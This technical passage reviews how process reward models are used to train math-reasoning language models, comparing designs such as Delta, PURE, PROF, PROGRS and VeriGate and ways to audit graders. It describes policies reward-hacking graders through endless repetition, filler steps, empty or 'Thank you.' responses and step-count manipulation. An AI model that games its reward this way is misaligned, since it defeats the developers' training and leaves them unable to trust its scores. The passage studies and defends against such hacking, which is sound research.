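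This last exploit does not depend on step scores, since it also worked on an ORM trained on the same data, although not until about step 400. It would have been harder to exploit a final-answer check this way, because neither 2.5 nor a matrix matches 204. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit by requiring exactly one answer and nothing after it.

### Repetition that both graders accept

An answer check does not catch everything that a PRM misses. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PRM scores, plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems, and doubled the weight of the PRM scores. Training was stable for its first 360 steps, while responses with wrong answers tended to be longer and more repetitive than those with right answers. The first long and highly repetitive responses with right answers appeared at step 361. Reward and accuracy had collapsed by step 365.

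The answer check accepted these responses because their final answers were right. The PRM accepted them because the repeated statements were still true, and its training data contained no examples of endless repetition. The collapse took about five policy updates, one per training step.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these responses caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but their attempt to confirm it was less clear. Training still collapsed when they gave the repetitive responses a reward of 0 instead of 1. They think the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector could not recognise. The PRM scores may instead have been the main cause, since they had double weight, applied to every problem, and would not have been affected by changing the answer reward.

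### Training runs that worked

Some policies have learned at least as much from a PRM as from an answer check. The table shows Cheng and colleagues' results with the minimum rule, as average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM, with an answer check on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
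| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone roughly matched the answer check without reference answers, and the runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. That policy scored 82.5% on AMC23, while the policy trained with the answer check scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, they averaged 46.0% and 45.3%, respectively. For the other two policies, the combined reward still leads the answer check by about 3.5 points when AMC23 is excluded.

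These are also the best checkpoints from each run, which matters most for the PRM-only column. By the end of the PRM-only runs, the model was producing "Thank you." and empty responses, while the PRM's reward kept rising. A developer would need some problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. The PRM was also scoring familiar kinds of problems, since its training labels and the problems used to train the model both came from MATH.

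Rahman and colleagues got their best overall results by using their PRM's final verdict as the reward, once the format rules were in place. This reward raised a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from an average of 34.5% on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for an answer check. The lead is still 3.7 points when averaged over 16 attempts per problem, so it is not due to a few lucky answers on small test sets.

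The written comments seem to have made the difference. With a PRM that marked the steps without commenting on them, the policy reached only 44.1%. As with the rubrics in the study by Mang and colleagues, some of the benefit may come from a stronger model. The PRM had 14 billion parameters and was trained on the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, while the policy had 7 billion. The successful reward was also a single verdict on the whole solution, so the policy could not exploit it by manipulating the number of steps. A reward that did use the step marks produced a higher score on three of the benchmarks, 44.0% against 41.1%, but it also led to ever longer solutions when nothing penalised extra steps.

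### DeepSeek's decision

*DeepSeek-R1* decided against learned reward models because the policy can exploit them and retraining them takes additional resources. Cheng and colleagues note that the paper lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

The experiments above mostly support the first reason. Policies found exploits in PRMs trained on human labels, Monte Carlo labels and a judge's labels, under every aggregation rule the researchers tried, and often within 100 training steps. The second reason follows from the first. When Cheng and colleagues penalised one form of repetition, the policy switched to another, so a developer who relied on retraining the PRM might have to keep retraining it for as long as the policy was learning. The successful runs were shorter and smaller than a leading model's training, and they don't show that a PRM would resist exploitation in a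 longer run.

DeepSeek has since returned to learned graders for training models to write proofs. An answer check is useless for proofs, so DeepSeek had to weigh the risk of exploitation against having no reward at all. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published later in 2025, used a learned grader's score as the reward. Researchers at Amazon have also continued to work on PRMs in two papers. *ScalePRM* uses the PRM as the reward, while the study by Ye and colleagues concludes that a PRM is safer as a filter on the training data.

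## Combining step scores with answer checks in training

If a developer adds a PRM's scores to the reward from an answer check, the larger number determines the result when the two disagree. Designs that avoid the exploits that plain addition allows cap the PRM's contribution or use the PRM only for a narrower purpose, such as ranking solutions that get the same result from the check.

The four solutions to the fraction problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* make a convenient test. Their invented scores are repeated here.

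| Solution | Working | Step scores | Mean | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sound | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.97 | accepts |
| B | lucky guess | 0.95, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.55 | accepts |
| C | one slip | 0.98, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.93 | rejects |
| D | nonsense | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.23 | rejects |

Nearly every design favours A over D. They differ in how they treat B and C.

### Capping the step rewards

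After a summed reward had taught their policy to write filler, Gao and colleagues tried two ways to limit the total. Let p_k be the PRM's score for step k of a solution with K steps. The first method, Clip, replaces each score with

$$\min(p_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above η earn nothing and the rest lose something, so extra steps can never raise the total. With η at 0.9, a hundred filler steps at 0.15 would cost 75 points. In plain addition they would have earned 15.

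However, Clip has no lower limit. If a PRM scores ten sound steps too low, at 0.3 each, the response loses 6 points in total, which is more than the 5 points that Gao and colleagues gave for a right answer. A one-line wrong response with a score of 0.99 loses nothing, so it would get a higher total reward.

The second method, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no PRM reward, because the answer check already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. When these rewards are added up, almost everything cancels:

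$$(p_1-p_2)+(p_2-p_3)+\dots+(p_{K-2}-p_{K-1})+p_{K-1}=p_1$$

The PRM therefore contributes only the first step's score to the total. A solution with a right answer scores at least 5 and one with a wrong answer at most 1, so the answer check always determines whether B or C scores higher.

The other scores still affect training. Reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step on, so after the same cancellation, step k is credited with p_k plus the answer reward. B's first step gets 5.95 and its faulty second step gets 5.10. An easy remark scored at 0.98 therefore gets more credit than a useful step scored at 0.90, if both leave the policy equally likely to reach the right answer. Applying Clip before Delta removes that advantage when both scores are above the threshold, which may be why the combination did best with greedy decoding on MATH.

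| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both methods prevented the collapse to 11% that plain addition had caused, but they improved little on the answer check alone. Across the six policies that Gao and colleagues trained, the combination beat the check by an average of 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling. The sampling gain is more convincing because it appeared for all six.

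### Crediting the weakest step

The minimum rule that Cheng and colleagues recommend also limits the total. In their method, PURE, the credit for step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

where r_t is the PRM's score and w is the lowest-scoring step. In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

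$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its score and all the others become zero.

Summed scores had encouraged the planning steps in their nine-step example and discouraged the attempt to solve the problem. With T at 0.1, the setting they used in training, the first five steps each get about −0.66, the next two about −0.58 and the last two almost zero. The rule no longer encourages planning, but it doesn't isolate the mistake, because the first error is step 5 and the four good steps before it get the same penalty.

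Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems raised average accuracy by 2 to 4 points over the PRM alone, but the largest of these gains shrinks to 0.6 points without AMC23. The check more clearly improved stability, since every run without it eventually collapsed.

Even on problems with an answer check, the PRM's score can outweigh the check. PRM scores run from about −1 to 1, and a right answer adds 1. If B is right but its worst step scores −0.8, and C is wrong but its worst step scores 0.76, B's reward is 0.2 and C's is 0.76. PURE uses only the PRM's score on the other 90% of problems, so it suits a developer with a good PRM and few reference answers.

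### Shaping that keeps the best policy the same

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. *Linking Process to Outcome* gives their formula as

$$R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Here s_t is the question and the steps so far, a_t is the next step, R is the original reward and γ is a discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function of the text so far. With γ = 1, the added terms cancel as they do in Delta, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Every solution to a question has the same Φ at the start, because the text is then only the question. If Φ is fixed at zero once a solution ends, every solution gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change their ranking. Delta narrowly fails this condition because its leftover term is the score of a step that the policy wrote.

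*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapted two later versions of this idea. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts a solution's mean step reward from each step's reward, so the step rewards always add up to zero. ADOPS adjusts rewards only where necessary. It raises a correct solution's PRM total if it is below the best attainable total, and lowers a wrong solution's total if it would otherwise reach that of a correct one.

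The methods were tested on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with every line labeled +1 or −1. Right solutions should reach the highest total of step rewards and answer reward found for their question, and wrong ones should not.

| Step reward | Right solutions below the top | Wrong solutions at the top | All misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, summed | 44.8% | 3.2% | 48.0% |
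| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 48% overstates the problem, because wrong solutions at the top account for only 3.2 of those percentage points. A right solution can also count as misranked because it is shorter than another right one. If one has five good lines and the other has seven, their totals are 6 and 8, and the shorter one counts as misranked. This rewards writing more but does not favour wrong answers.

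Delta's result depends heavily on the weights. In this test, a right answer adds 1, but the first line's label can change the total by 2, so a wrong solution with a good first line gets 1 and a right solution with a bad first line gets 0. If a right answer added more than 2, every right solution would outrank every wrong one. The weights that Gao and colleagues used easily ensure this, since their answer reward is 5 and their PRM's scores vary by at most 1. A larger answer reward would not remove the 0.6%, because right solutions with a good first line would still outrank those with a bad one.

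When the training reward adds up step labels and then adds the answer check, the weight on the answer check needs to grow with the length of the solutions. If each good step earns one point, a correct solution with five good steps outscores a wrong one with 30 only if the correct answer is worth more than 25 points.

Some of Delta's 13.5% may not be meaningful misrankings. With these weights, a wrong solution can normally rank first only if the question has no right solutions or if every right solution has a bad first line. Those right solutions would be part of the 0.6%, so with about 15 solutions per question, such cases could explain at most about 8 of the 13.5 points. The rest probably come from questions with no right solution, where a wrong solution has to rank first.

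The zeros for GRM follow from its definition, which makes a solution's total reward equal to its answer reward. The PRM therefore contributes nothing in GRPO with one reward per solution. It still provides some signal if each step gets credit for the rewards from that step onward. B's step rewards become 0.40, −0.45 and 0.05, and their sums from each step onward are 0, −0.40 and 0.05. Adding 1 for the right answer gives the first step 1.00 and the faulty second step 0.60.

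That signal is useful, but the guarantee covers total rewards and doesn't automatically extend to it. Under GRM, each step's reward depends on later steps through the mean, so leaving earlier rewards out of a step's credit can change which steps training favours. A true potential avoids this problem. With γ = 1, the credit for step t is the answer reward minus Φ(s_t), which is fixed before the policy writes the step. Subtracting it can make training less noisy, but it can't favour one possible step over another.

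If the PRM is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, it also can't correct the answer check's mistakes. The lucky guess B and the sound solution A end with the same total. These methods therefore suit a developer who accepts the check's definition of success and wants the policy to learn faster. Forbes and colleagues ranked existing solutions and report no training run, so their results don't show how much faster the policy would learn.

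### Dropping the solutions on which the graders disagree

PROF, the filter from Ye and colleagues, leaves the answer check as the only reward and uses the PRM to choose which solutions to train on. The policy writes n solutions, and training uses m of them. Each solution gets a consistency score

$$\left[\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^h-\lambda\,I(H=1 \text{ or } H\ge H_\lambda)\right]\cdot r^o$$

where r^h is the PRM's score for step h of H, and r^o is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The term with λ penalises solutions with a single step or with too many, two of the exploits that policies had learned.

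PROF ranks right and wrong solutions separately and keeps the numbers of each as equal as possible. Among right solutions it keeps those with the highest scores. One version, PROF-POS, picks wrong solutions at random. The other, PROF-BOTH, is meant to keep wrong solutions with weak steps and drop those with strong ones. (Read literally, the printed algorithm does the reverse for wrong solutions, but the paper describes the intention clearly.)

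If n is 4 and m is 2, PROF-BOTH keeps A and D, so training neither reinforces the lucky guess nor penalises the near miss. A false alarm also does less harm than it does in a blended reward. If an unusual but valid solution gets a low score, training does not reinforce it, but does not directly push the policy away from it either.

The filter detects flawed reasoning only crudely. Claude had judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of the untrained policy's right answers. Removing the lower-scored half of these right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, whereas removing half at random would have removed 50% on average. The equivalent counts for 1,000 right answers are as follows.

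| | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 263 | 737 | 26% |
| Removed | 173 | 327 | 35% |
| Kept | 90 | 410 | 18% |

About 65% of the solutions the filter removed were sound. It removed 44% of all sound solutions to reduce the share of flawed solutions from 26% to 18%.

Accuracy still improved in most comparisons. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer check | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
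|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Losing sound solutions may do little harm when the policy can generate more of them. The paper estimates that training on a solution takes three times as much compute as generating it, and PROF beat the answer check by almost 2 points at matched compute. Filtering at random did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so the PRM's ranking seems to matter. The ranking doesn't have to be very good, though. The 7B policy still reached 51.0% with PROF-POS when a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM did the ranking.

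With Llama, PROF-BOTH led to lower accuracy than the answer check alone. It filtered both right and wrong solutions using a PRM trained on solutions from the Qwen family. Ye and colleagues suggest PROF-POS when the PRM is less reliable.

The evidence for better reasoning is more modest. On the test problems, Claude found flaws in 6% of the right answers from the policy trained with PROF, compared with 8% for GRPO. The balancing rule limits what the filter can do on hard questions, where lucky guesses make up a larger share of right answers. If n is 8, m is 4 and only one solution has the right answer, PROF must keep that solution, however bad its reasoning is.

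### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

PROGRS, the method from Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, keeps all the solutions and adds a PRM bonus to the usual GRPO advantage:

$$A_i^{\text{final}}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\,\tilde S_i, \qquad \tilde S_i=\begin{cases}S_i & \text{right answer}\\ S_i-\mu_{\text{wrong}} & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

S_i is the solution's process score, and μ_wrong is the average process score of the wrong solutions to the same question. If S is the mean step score and λ is 1, A gets 1.97, B gets 1.55, C gets −0.65 and D gets −1.35. The answer check determines the sign of the reward, while the PRM makes B's reward smaller than A's and C's penalty smaller than D's.

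When every solution in the group is wrong, the outcome advantages are all zero, so only the PRM's ranking affects training. The confident solution that gave 3/4 as the maximum of a fraction then gets a positive advantage of 0.093λ, so training makes that wrong solution slightly more likely.

The table below shows results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The outcome-only runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The last column averages all six benchmarks.

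| Training | Solutions per question | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 8 | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| Outcomes only | 16 | 69.7% | 31.5% |
| Process scores without centring | 8 | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 35.6% |

Centring accounts for most of the improvement. Part of the rest comes from the penalty for scores that vary within a group of steps. MATH-500 accuracy was 71.8% with centring but without that penalty.

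The gains did not clearly carry over to a 7B policy. With eight solutions per question, PROGRS beat the stronger outcome-only run by 4.2 points on MATH-500, 2.8 on OlympiadBench and 1.5 on Minerva Math, but trailed it by 9 points on AMC23 and by less on the two AIME sets. PROGRS averaged 42.1% over the six benchmarks, against 42.6% for the outcome-only run. With four solutions per question, PROGRS scored 70.9% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for the stronger outcome-only run.

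### Does centring leave the expected update unchanged?

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues say it does. On their account, centring only makes training less noisy, because the term it subtracts has an expected value of zero. They cite the score-function identity, which says that for a policy π, summing over every possible solution o,

$$\sum_{o}\pi(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)=\nabla\sum_{o}\pi(o)=\nabla 1=0$$

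But centring subtracts μ_wrong only from wrong solutions. Let P be the probability that the policy answers correctly. The sum over wrong solutions is

$$\sum_{o\ \text{wrong}}\pi(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)=\nabla\sum_{o\ \text{wrong}}\pi(o)=\nabla(1-P)=-\nabla P$$

This is zero only when changes in the policy no longer affect the probability of success. Subtracting a positive multiple of it adds a push in the direction of ∇P, towards right answers.

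The same result follows without calculus. Adding a constant to every solution's reward doesn't change the expected update, so subtracting 0.56 from the wrong ones has the same expected effect as adding 0.56 to the right ones. The average process score of wrong solutions in the study was about 0.56. Centring therefore widened the gap between right and wrong solutions by about 0.56λ on average. (This treats μ_wrong as fixed. Estimating it from the same solutions also weakens the PRM's ranking slightly.)

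The method may work partly for this reason. Subtracting the average score of all solutions, right and wrong, leaves the direction of the expected update almost unchanged. When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tried that with four solutions per question, accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS. A useful control would skip centring and raise the answer reward by 0.56λ instead. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from giving the answer check more weight. If it didn't, the reduction in noise would probably matter too.

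### PRMs that learn from the answer check

A fixed PRM falls behind as the policy learns to write text unlike the PRM's training data. Updating the PRM during training requires new labels, and an implicit reward model can take them from the answer check. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward for a whole solution y as a log ratio of two language models' probabilities, which splits into one term per token:

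$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the reward model, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the scale. Developers train the total to predict whether the answer is right, then use the terms for a step's tokens as that step's score. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

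PRIME, a training method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, applies this idea during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME derives its token rewards from outcome labels while the policy trains. If the policy learns to add padding that earns high scores despite wrong answers, the next updates can train the reward model to score that padding lower.

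The answer label, though, gives the reward model no signal about what the check misses. Solution B counts as a success, so the total reward for its tokens should be high. *Linking Process to Outcome* points out that the label also doesn't determine how that total is divided among the steps. PRIME also needs answers that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this requirement by training an implicit reward model on pairs of runs, which only requires knowing which run was better.

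*Linking Process to Outcome* makes the connection to the answer more explicit. Its method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that it was still reachable before. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t, and the reward for that step, are

$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr), \qquad r_t=\log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

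The rewards add up to log S(T), where S(T) is the predicted probability that the finished solution of T steps is correct. No reward is above zero, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the total.

The paper derives this reward from the 1999 shaping formula, with log S(t) as the potential, but the formula's guarantee of preserving the best policy does not apply. The total bonus varies between solutions because S(T) does. Without an answer check, the original reward is zero for every solution, so there is no best policy to preserve. CRM is better understood as a learned outcome reward divided among the steps. Like the product rule, it could in principle favour a solution that stops after a harmless opening sentence, although the paper reports stable training.

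The paper compared several methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and testing it on six benchmarks. The last column leaves out the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each.

| Reward | Average of six | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 43.7% | 53.8% |
| PRIME | 44.5% | 56.0% |
| PURE, no answer check | 42.2% | 53.4% |
| PURE with answer check | 46.7% | 58.4% |
| CRM, no answer check | 48.5% | 56.2% |
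| CRM with answer check | 49.7% | 59.5% |

CRM did well without an answer check during training, but its reward model had already learned from answer labels and *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels. Adding the check gained another 3.3 points on the four larger sets. CRM's reward model training also pushes S(T) towards 1 for every solution with a right answer, which treats all its steps as sound even when the answer was a lucky guess.

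### Using step scores only when the check is silent

*VeriGate*, published in May 2026, gives the answer check priority. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, training is ordinary GRPO and the PRM plays no part. If every solution is wrong, GRPO has nothing to learn from, and the PRM takes over. Each step then gets the sum of the scores from that point on, normalised across all the steps in the group:

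$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

where r_{i,k} is the score for step k of solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover every step of every solution to the question.

This fallback is used often. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH questions before training and on 39.9% after one epoch. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%. The PRM therefore supplies the signal on the hard questions, where the paper finds that PRM scores match correctness least well.

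The gate mattered more than the way the PRM's scores were used. These are the 1.5B policy's averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's summed scores | 21.7% | 27.8% |

GRPO with the answer check alone averaged 24.8%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that also uses only the check, averaged 26.6%, which is 1.2 percentage points below VeriGate. The paper reports average improvements of about 20% for the 1.5B policy and 12% for a 7B policy, but these are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two-thirds of the 12% comes from AIME, where the 7B policy went from solving two problems to solving three (6.67% to 10%).

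*VeriGate* proves that its advantages don't change if a policy raises every cumulative score for a question by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same positive factor. That rules out uniform inflation of the scores, but not padding a single solution with extra steps. Suppose two wrong solutions have 4 and 20 steps, all scored at 0.9. The first step's cumulative score is 3.6 in the short solution and 18 in the long one, and the mean over all 24 steps is 8.25. All four steps of the short solution therefore get negative advantages, while the first 11 steps of the long solution get positive advantages. The 512-token cap on responses in the 1.5B runs may have limited such padding.

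A gate of this kind doesn't guarantee that training will improve the policy. Gan and colleagues used a similar gate, and their policy ended up no better than before training. Their PRM and policy were different from VeriGate's, so comparing the two results doesn't show which part of VeriGate's design made the difference.

The gate also has no effect when every answer is right, even if some of the reasoning is bad. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained models in a setting where a program could compute the true process reward exactly, and found that outcome-only rewards saturate and models stop learning from them.

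Another way to limit the PRM is to phase it out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos with tools. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agent kept gathering evidence and often failed to deliver a result. It ran out of room in 44.1% of runs, compared with 0.3% with outcome rewards alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, and improved by 0.141 on a fourth type, compared with 0.050. This schedule was chosen because the outcome reward had started to decline at update 30 in the earlier run, so a developer with a new task would have to find the right timing again.

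The strictest combination gives the outcome reward only if every step passes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes this rule as well as a weighted average of the outcome and process rewards. Under the strict rule, B, C and an empty response all earn nothing, but a single false alarm also leaves a sound solution with no reward. Judging by the OlympiadBench results of the Qwen team's 7B PRM, about one sound solution in seven would go unrewarded, and about half of the lucky guesses would still be rewarded.

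### Which grader the developer has to trust

| Design | Right answer, low step scores (B) | Wrong answer, high step scores (C) | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, with a large answer reward | Rewarded, with less credit for weak steps | Penalised | The check is right about solutions, and the PRM about steps |
| PURE | Can lose to C | Can beat B | The PRM is usually right |
| GRM | Rewarded as much as A | Penalised as much as D | The check defines success |
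| ADOPS | Rewarded as much as A | Kept below every right answer, but can rank above D | The check defines success, and the PRM can rank wrong answers |
| PROF-BOTH | Usually dropped | Usually dropped | Neither is reliable when they disagree |
| PROGRS | Rewarded less than A | Penalised less than D | The check is right, and the PRM can rank the rest |
| PRIME | Rewarded, and the PRM learns to approve it | Penalised, and the PRM learns to reject it | The check can teach the PRM |
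| VeriGate | Rewarded as much as A | Penalised, or favoured if every answer is wrong | The check is right whenever it separates the solutions |
| Both must approve | Not rewarded | Not rewarded | A false alarm costs less than a false reward |

In B and C, the grader that objects is right, but the same treatment applies when it is wrong. For example, a right answer that the check rejects because of its format falls in C's column. Delta penalises it in full, and so does VeriGate if another solution in the group passes. PROGRS reduces the penalty, and PROF-BOTH often avoids it by dropping the solution. None of these designs rewards the rejected solution while another solution passes.

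A sound but unusual solution that the PRM scores low falls in B's column. VeriGate, GRM and ADOPS reward it in full, PROF tends to discard it, and the strict rule gives it no reward. A developer with a reliable check and an unreliable PRM is therefore better off with VeriGate or a large answer reward, while one whose check often rejects right answers has a reason to prefer PROF-BOTH.

The published results don't show which of these designs is best, because no study has run them all with the same policy, PRM and training problems. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compared their PROGRS results for the 1.5B policy with the figures Ye and colleagues had published for PROF. PROGRS was ahead on MATH-500, 74.8% to 73.2%, and well behind on Minerva Math, 22.4% to 30.0%. The two policies had trained on different problems, which could explain either gap.

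## Finding out which scorer is wrong

A developer can find out which scorer is wrong by asking experts to read a sample of solutions. The sample has to include solutions on which the PRM and the answer check agree, because both can be wrong at once.

### An audit of 1,000 solutions

Suppose both graders have scored 1,000 solutions, and experts read 50 random ones from each of three groups. The numbers in this example are invented.

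| PRM score | Answer check | Solutions | Experts' findings in 50 | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | accepts | 560 | 5 have flawed reasoning | 56 flawed |
| High | rejects | 90 | 10 are right, but in an unexpected form | 18 wrongly rejected |
| Low | accepts | 110 | 30 have flawed reasoning | 66 flawed |
| Low | rejects | 240 | none read | unknown |

The check accepted 670 solutions, of which about 122 had flawed reasoning. The PRM gave low scores to 66 of those (54%). It also gave low scores to 44 of the 548 accepted solutions with sound reasoning, a false alarm rate of 8%. The check rejected 90 solutions that the PRM scored highly. It was wrong to reject 18 of them, and the PRM probably missed an error in the other 72.

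If the experts had read only the disagreements, they would not have known about the estimated 56 flawed solutions that both graders approved. That estimate is also the least certain. The experts found 5 flawed solutions in the 50 they read, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%, or 24 to 120 solutions in the whole group. Even if the 66 were exact, that range means the PRM's catch rate could be from 35% to 73%. If the experts read 200 solutions from this group and again found a tenth of them flawed, the interval would narrow to between 37 and 84 solutions.

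In this audit, a training filter that dropped all 200 disagreements would remove the 66 flawed solutions with right answers, but also 62 good ones (the 44 false alarms and the 18 wrong rejections). Fixing the answer matching first would keep the 18 wrongly rejected solutions. The 240 unread solutions may include more wrong rejections, because a sound but unusual solution can also end with an oddly written answer.

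*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit of verdicts from programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to check a model's counterexamples. One of the researchers judged 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs and found no wrong verdict caused by a faulty program, though the fault rate could still be as high as about 2%. The team audited verdicts instead of code because the programs used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but correct on the cases that arose.

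Smaller audits are much less informative. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) had one independent annotator compare 22 pairs of proofs on each aspect of quality, and warns of substantial sampling error. With 22 pairs, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The paper adds that model judges may become less reliable as new models develop new styles of proof, so an audit can also go out of date.

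Experts should label the answer and the reasoning separately, as they did for PRIME, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of college-level problems. On PRIME, CompassVerifier-32B and GPT-5 in thinking mode were almost equally accurate on final answers (88.7% and 90.2%), but not on whole solutions (73.3% and 88.1%). An audit with only answer labels would have missed most of that difference. The difference also seems to matter in training, because judges' accuracy on PRIME correlated strongly with how much policies improved when trained with those judges (R² above 0.92).

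### Auditing a grader before training

An audit can also test how a grader ranks solutions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* does this for a non-mathematical task in which a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. A program can compute exactly which features of the request mattered, so the true quality of every explanation is known.

The audit uses pairs of explanations of different quality. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the worse explanation higher, counting a tie as half. The audit also records whether the grader's scores are too high or too low on average.

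A grader that looked only at the allow-or-block decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. Another grader rewarded explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision, but didn't penalise them for citing irrelevant features. Its selection error was 0.208, and its scores were too high. Policies trained on this grader learned to cite nearly every feature. In one run, the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

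A policy trained on a language-model judge ended up performing as well as one trained on the exact reward, although the judge had looked risky because its scores at the start of training were well above the true ones. The audit found that the judge had a selection error of only 0.090 and a slight tendency to score too low. When the researchers repeated the experiments with other models and software, the grader that ignored irrelevant features did harm in all 10 runs, though less than in the original ones. The audit is therefore better at predicting what kind of failure will occur than how severe it will be.

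A developer could audit a PRM in the same way, using pairs of solutions that reach the same right answer, one with sound reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. An answer check scores both solutions in each pair equally, so its selection error is exactly 0.5. A PRM adds useful information about the reasoning only if its selection error is clearly below 0.5.

### Changing one thing at a time

After an audit finds errors, a developer can look for their cause by changing one part of the input and seeing whether the scorer's verdict changes.

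| Change | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the final answer in an equivalent form | If the check's verdict changes, the check is at fault |
| Reword the solution without changing the mathematics | If the PRM's score changes a lot, it depends on style |
| Swap the question or change its numbers | If the score stays high, the PRM is not comparing the solution with the question |
| Sample new continuations from the suspect step | If they succeed as often as continuations from the step before, the step probably did no harm |
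| Use a PRM trained on another kind of label | If only one PRM objects, the cause may be its labels |
| Translate the step for a formal proof checker | If the checker accepts a faithful translation, the step is valid |

In the counting solution to the committee problem, the valid first step had an invented score of 0.35. A developer who didn't know the step was valid could sample 64 continuations from just before it and 64 from just after it. If 32 of the first set and 34 of the second succeed, the low score is probably a false alarm. If only 3 of the second set succeed, either the step is wrong or the model can't continue a valid but unfamiliar argument, and a stronger model might show which. Eight continuations from each point would be too few, because the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 25 percentage points. Reading some of the successful continuations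 also helps, because they may have reached the right answer by correcting the step.

Ye and colleagues used resampling to compare a policy trained with their filter, PROF, to one trained with ordinary GRPO. They took questions that both policies had answered correctly and sampled eight continuations from each step. Continuations from the PROF policy's steps succeeded more often, by 9.2% on MATH-500 and 37.4% on Minerva Math. This is evidence of better steps only if the same model wrote both sets of continuations, because otherwise the PROF policy may just be better at finishing solutions.

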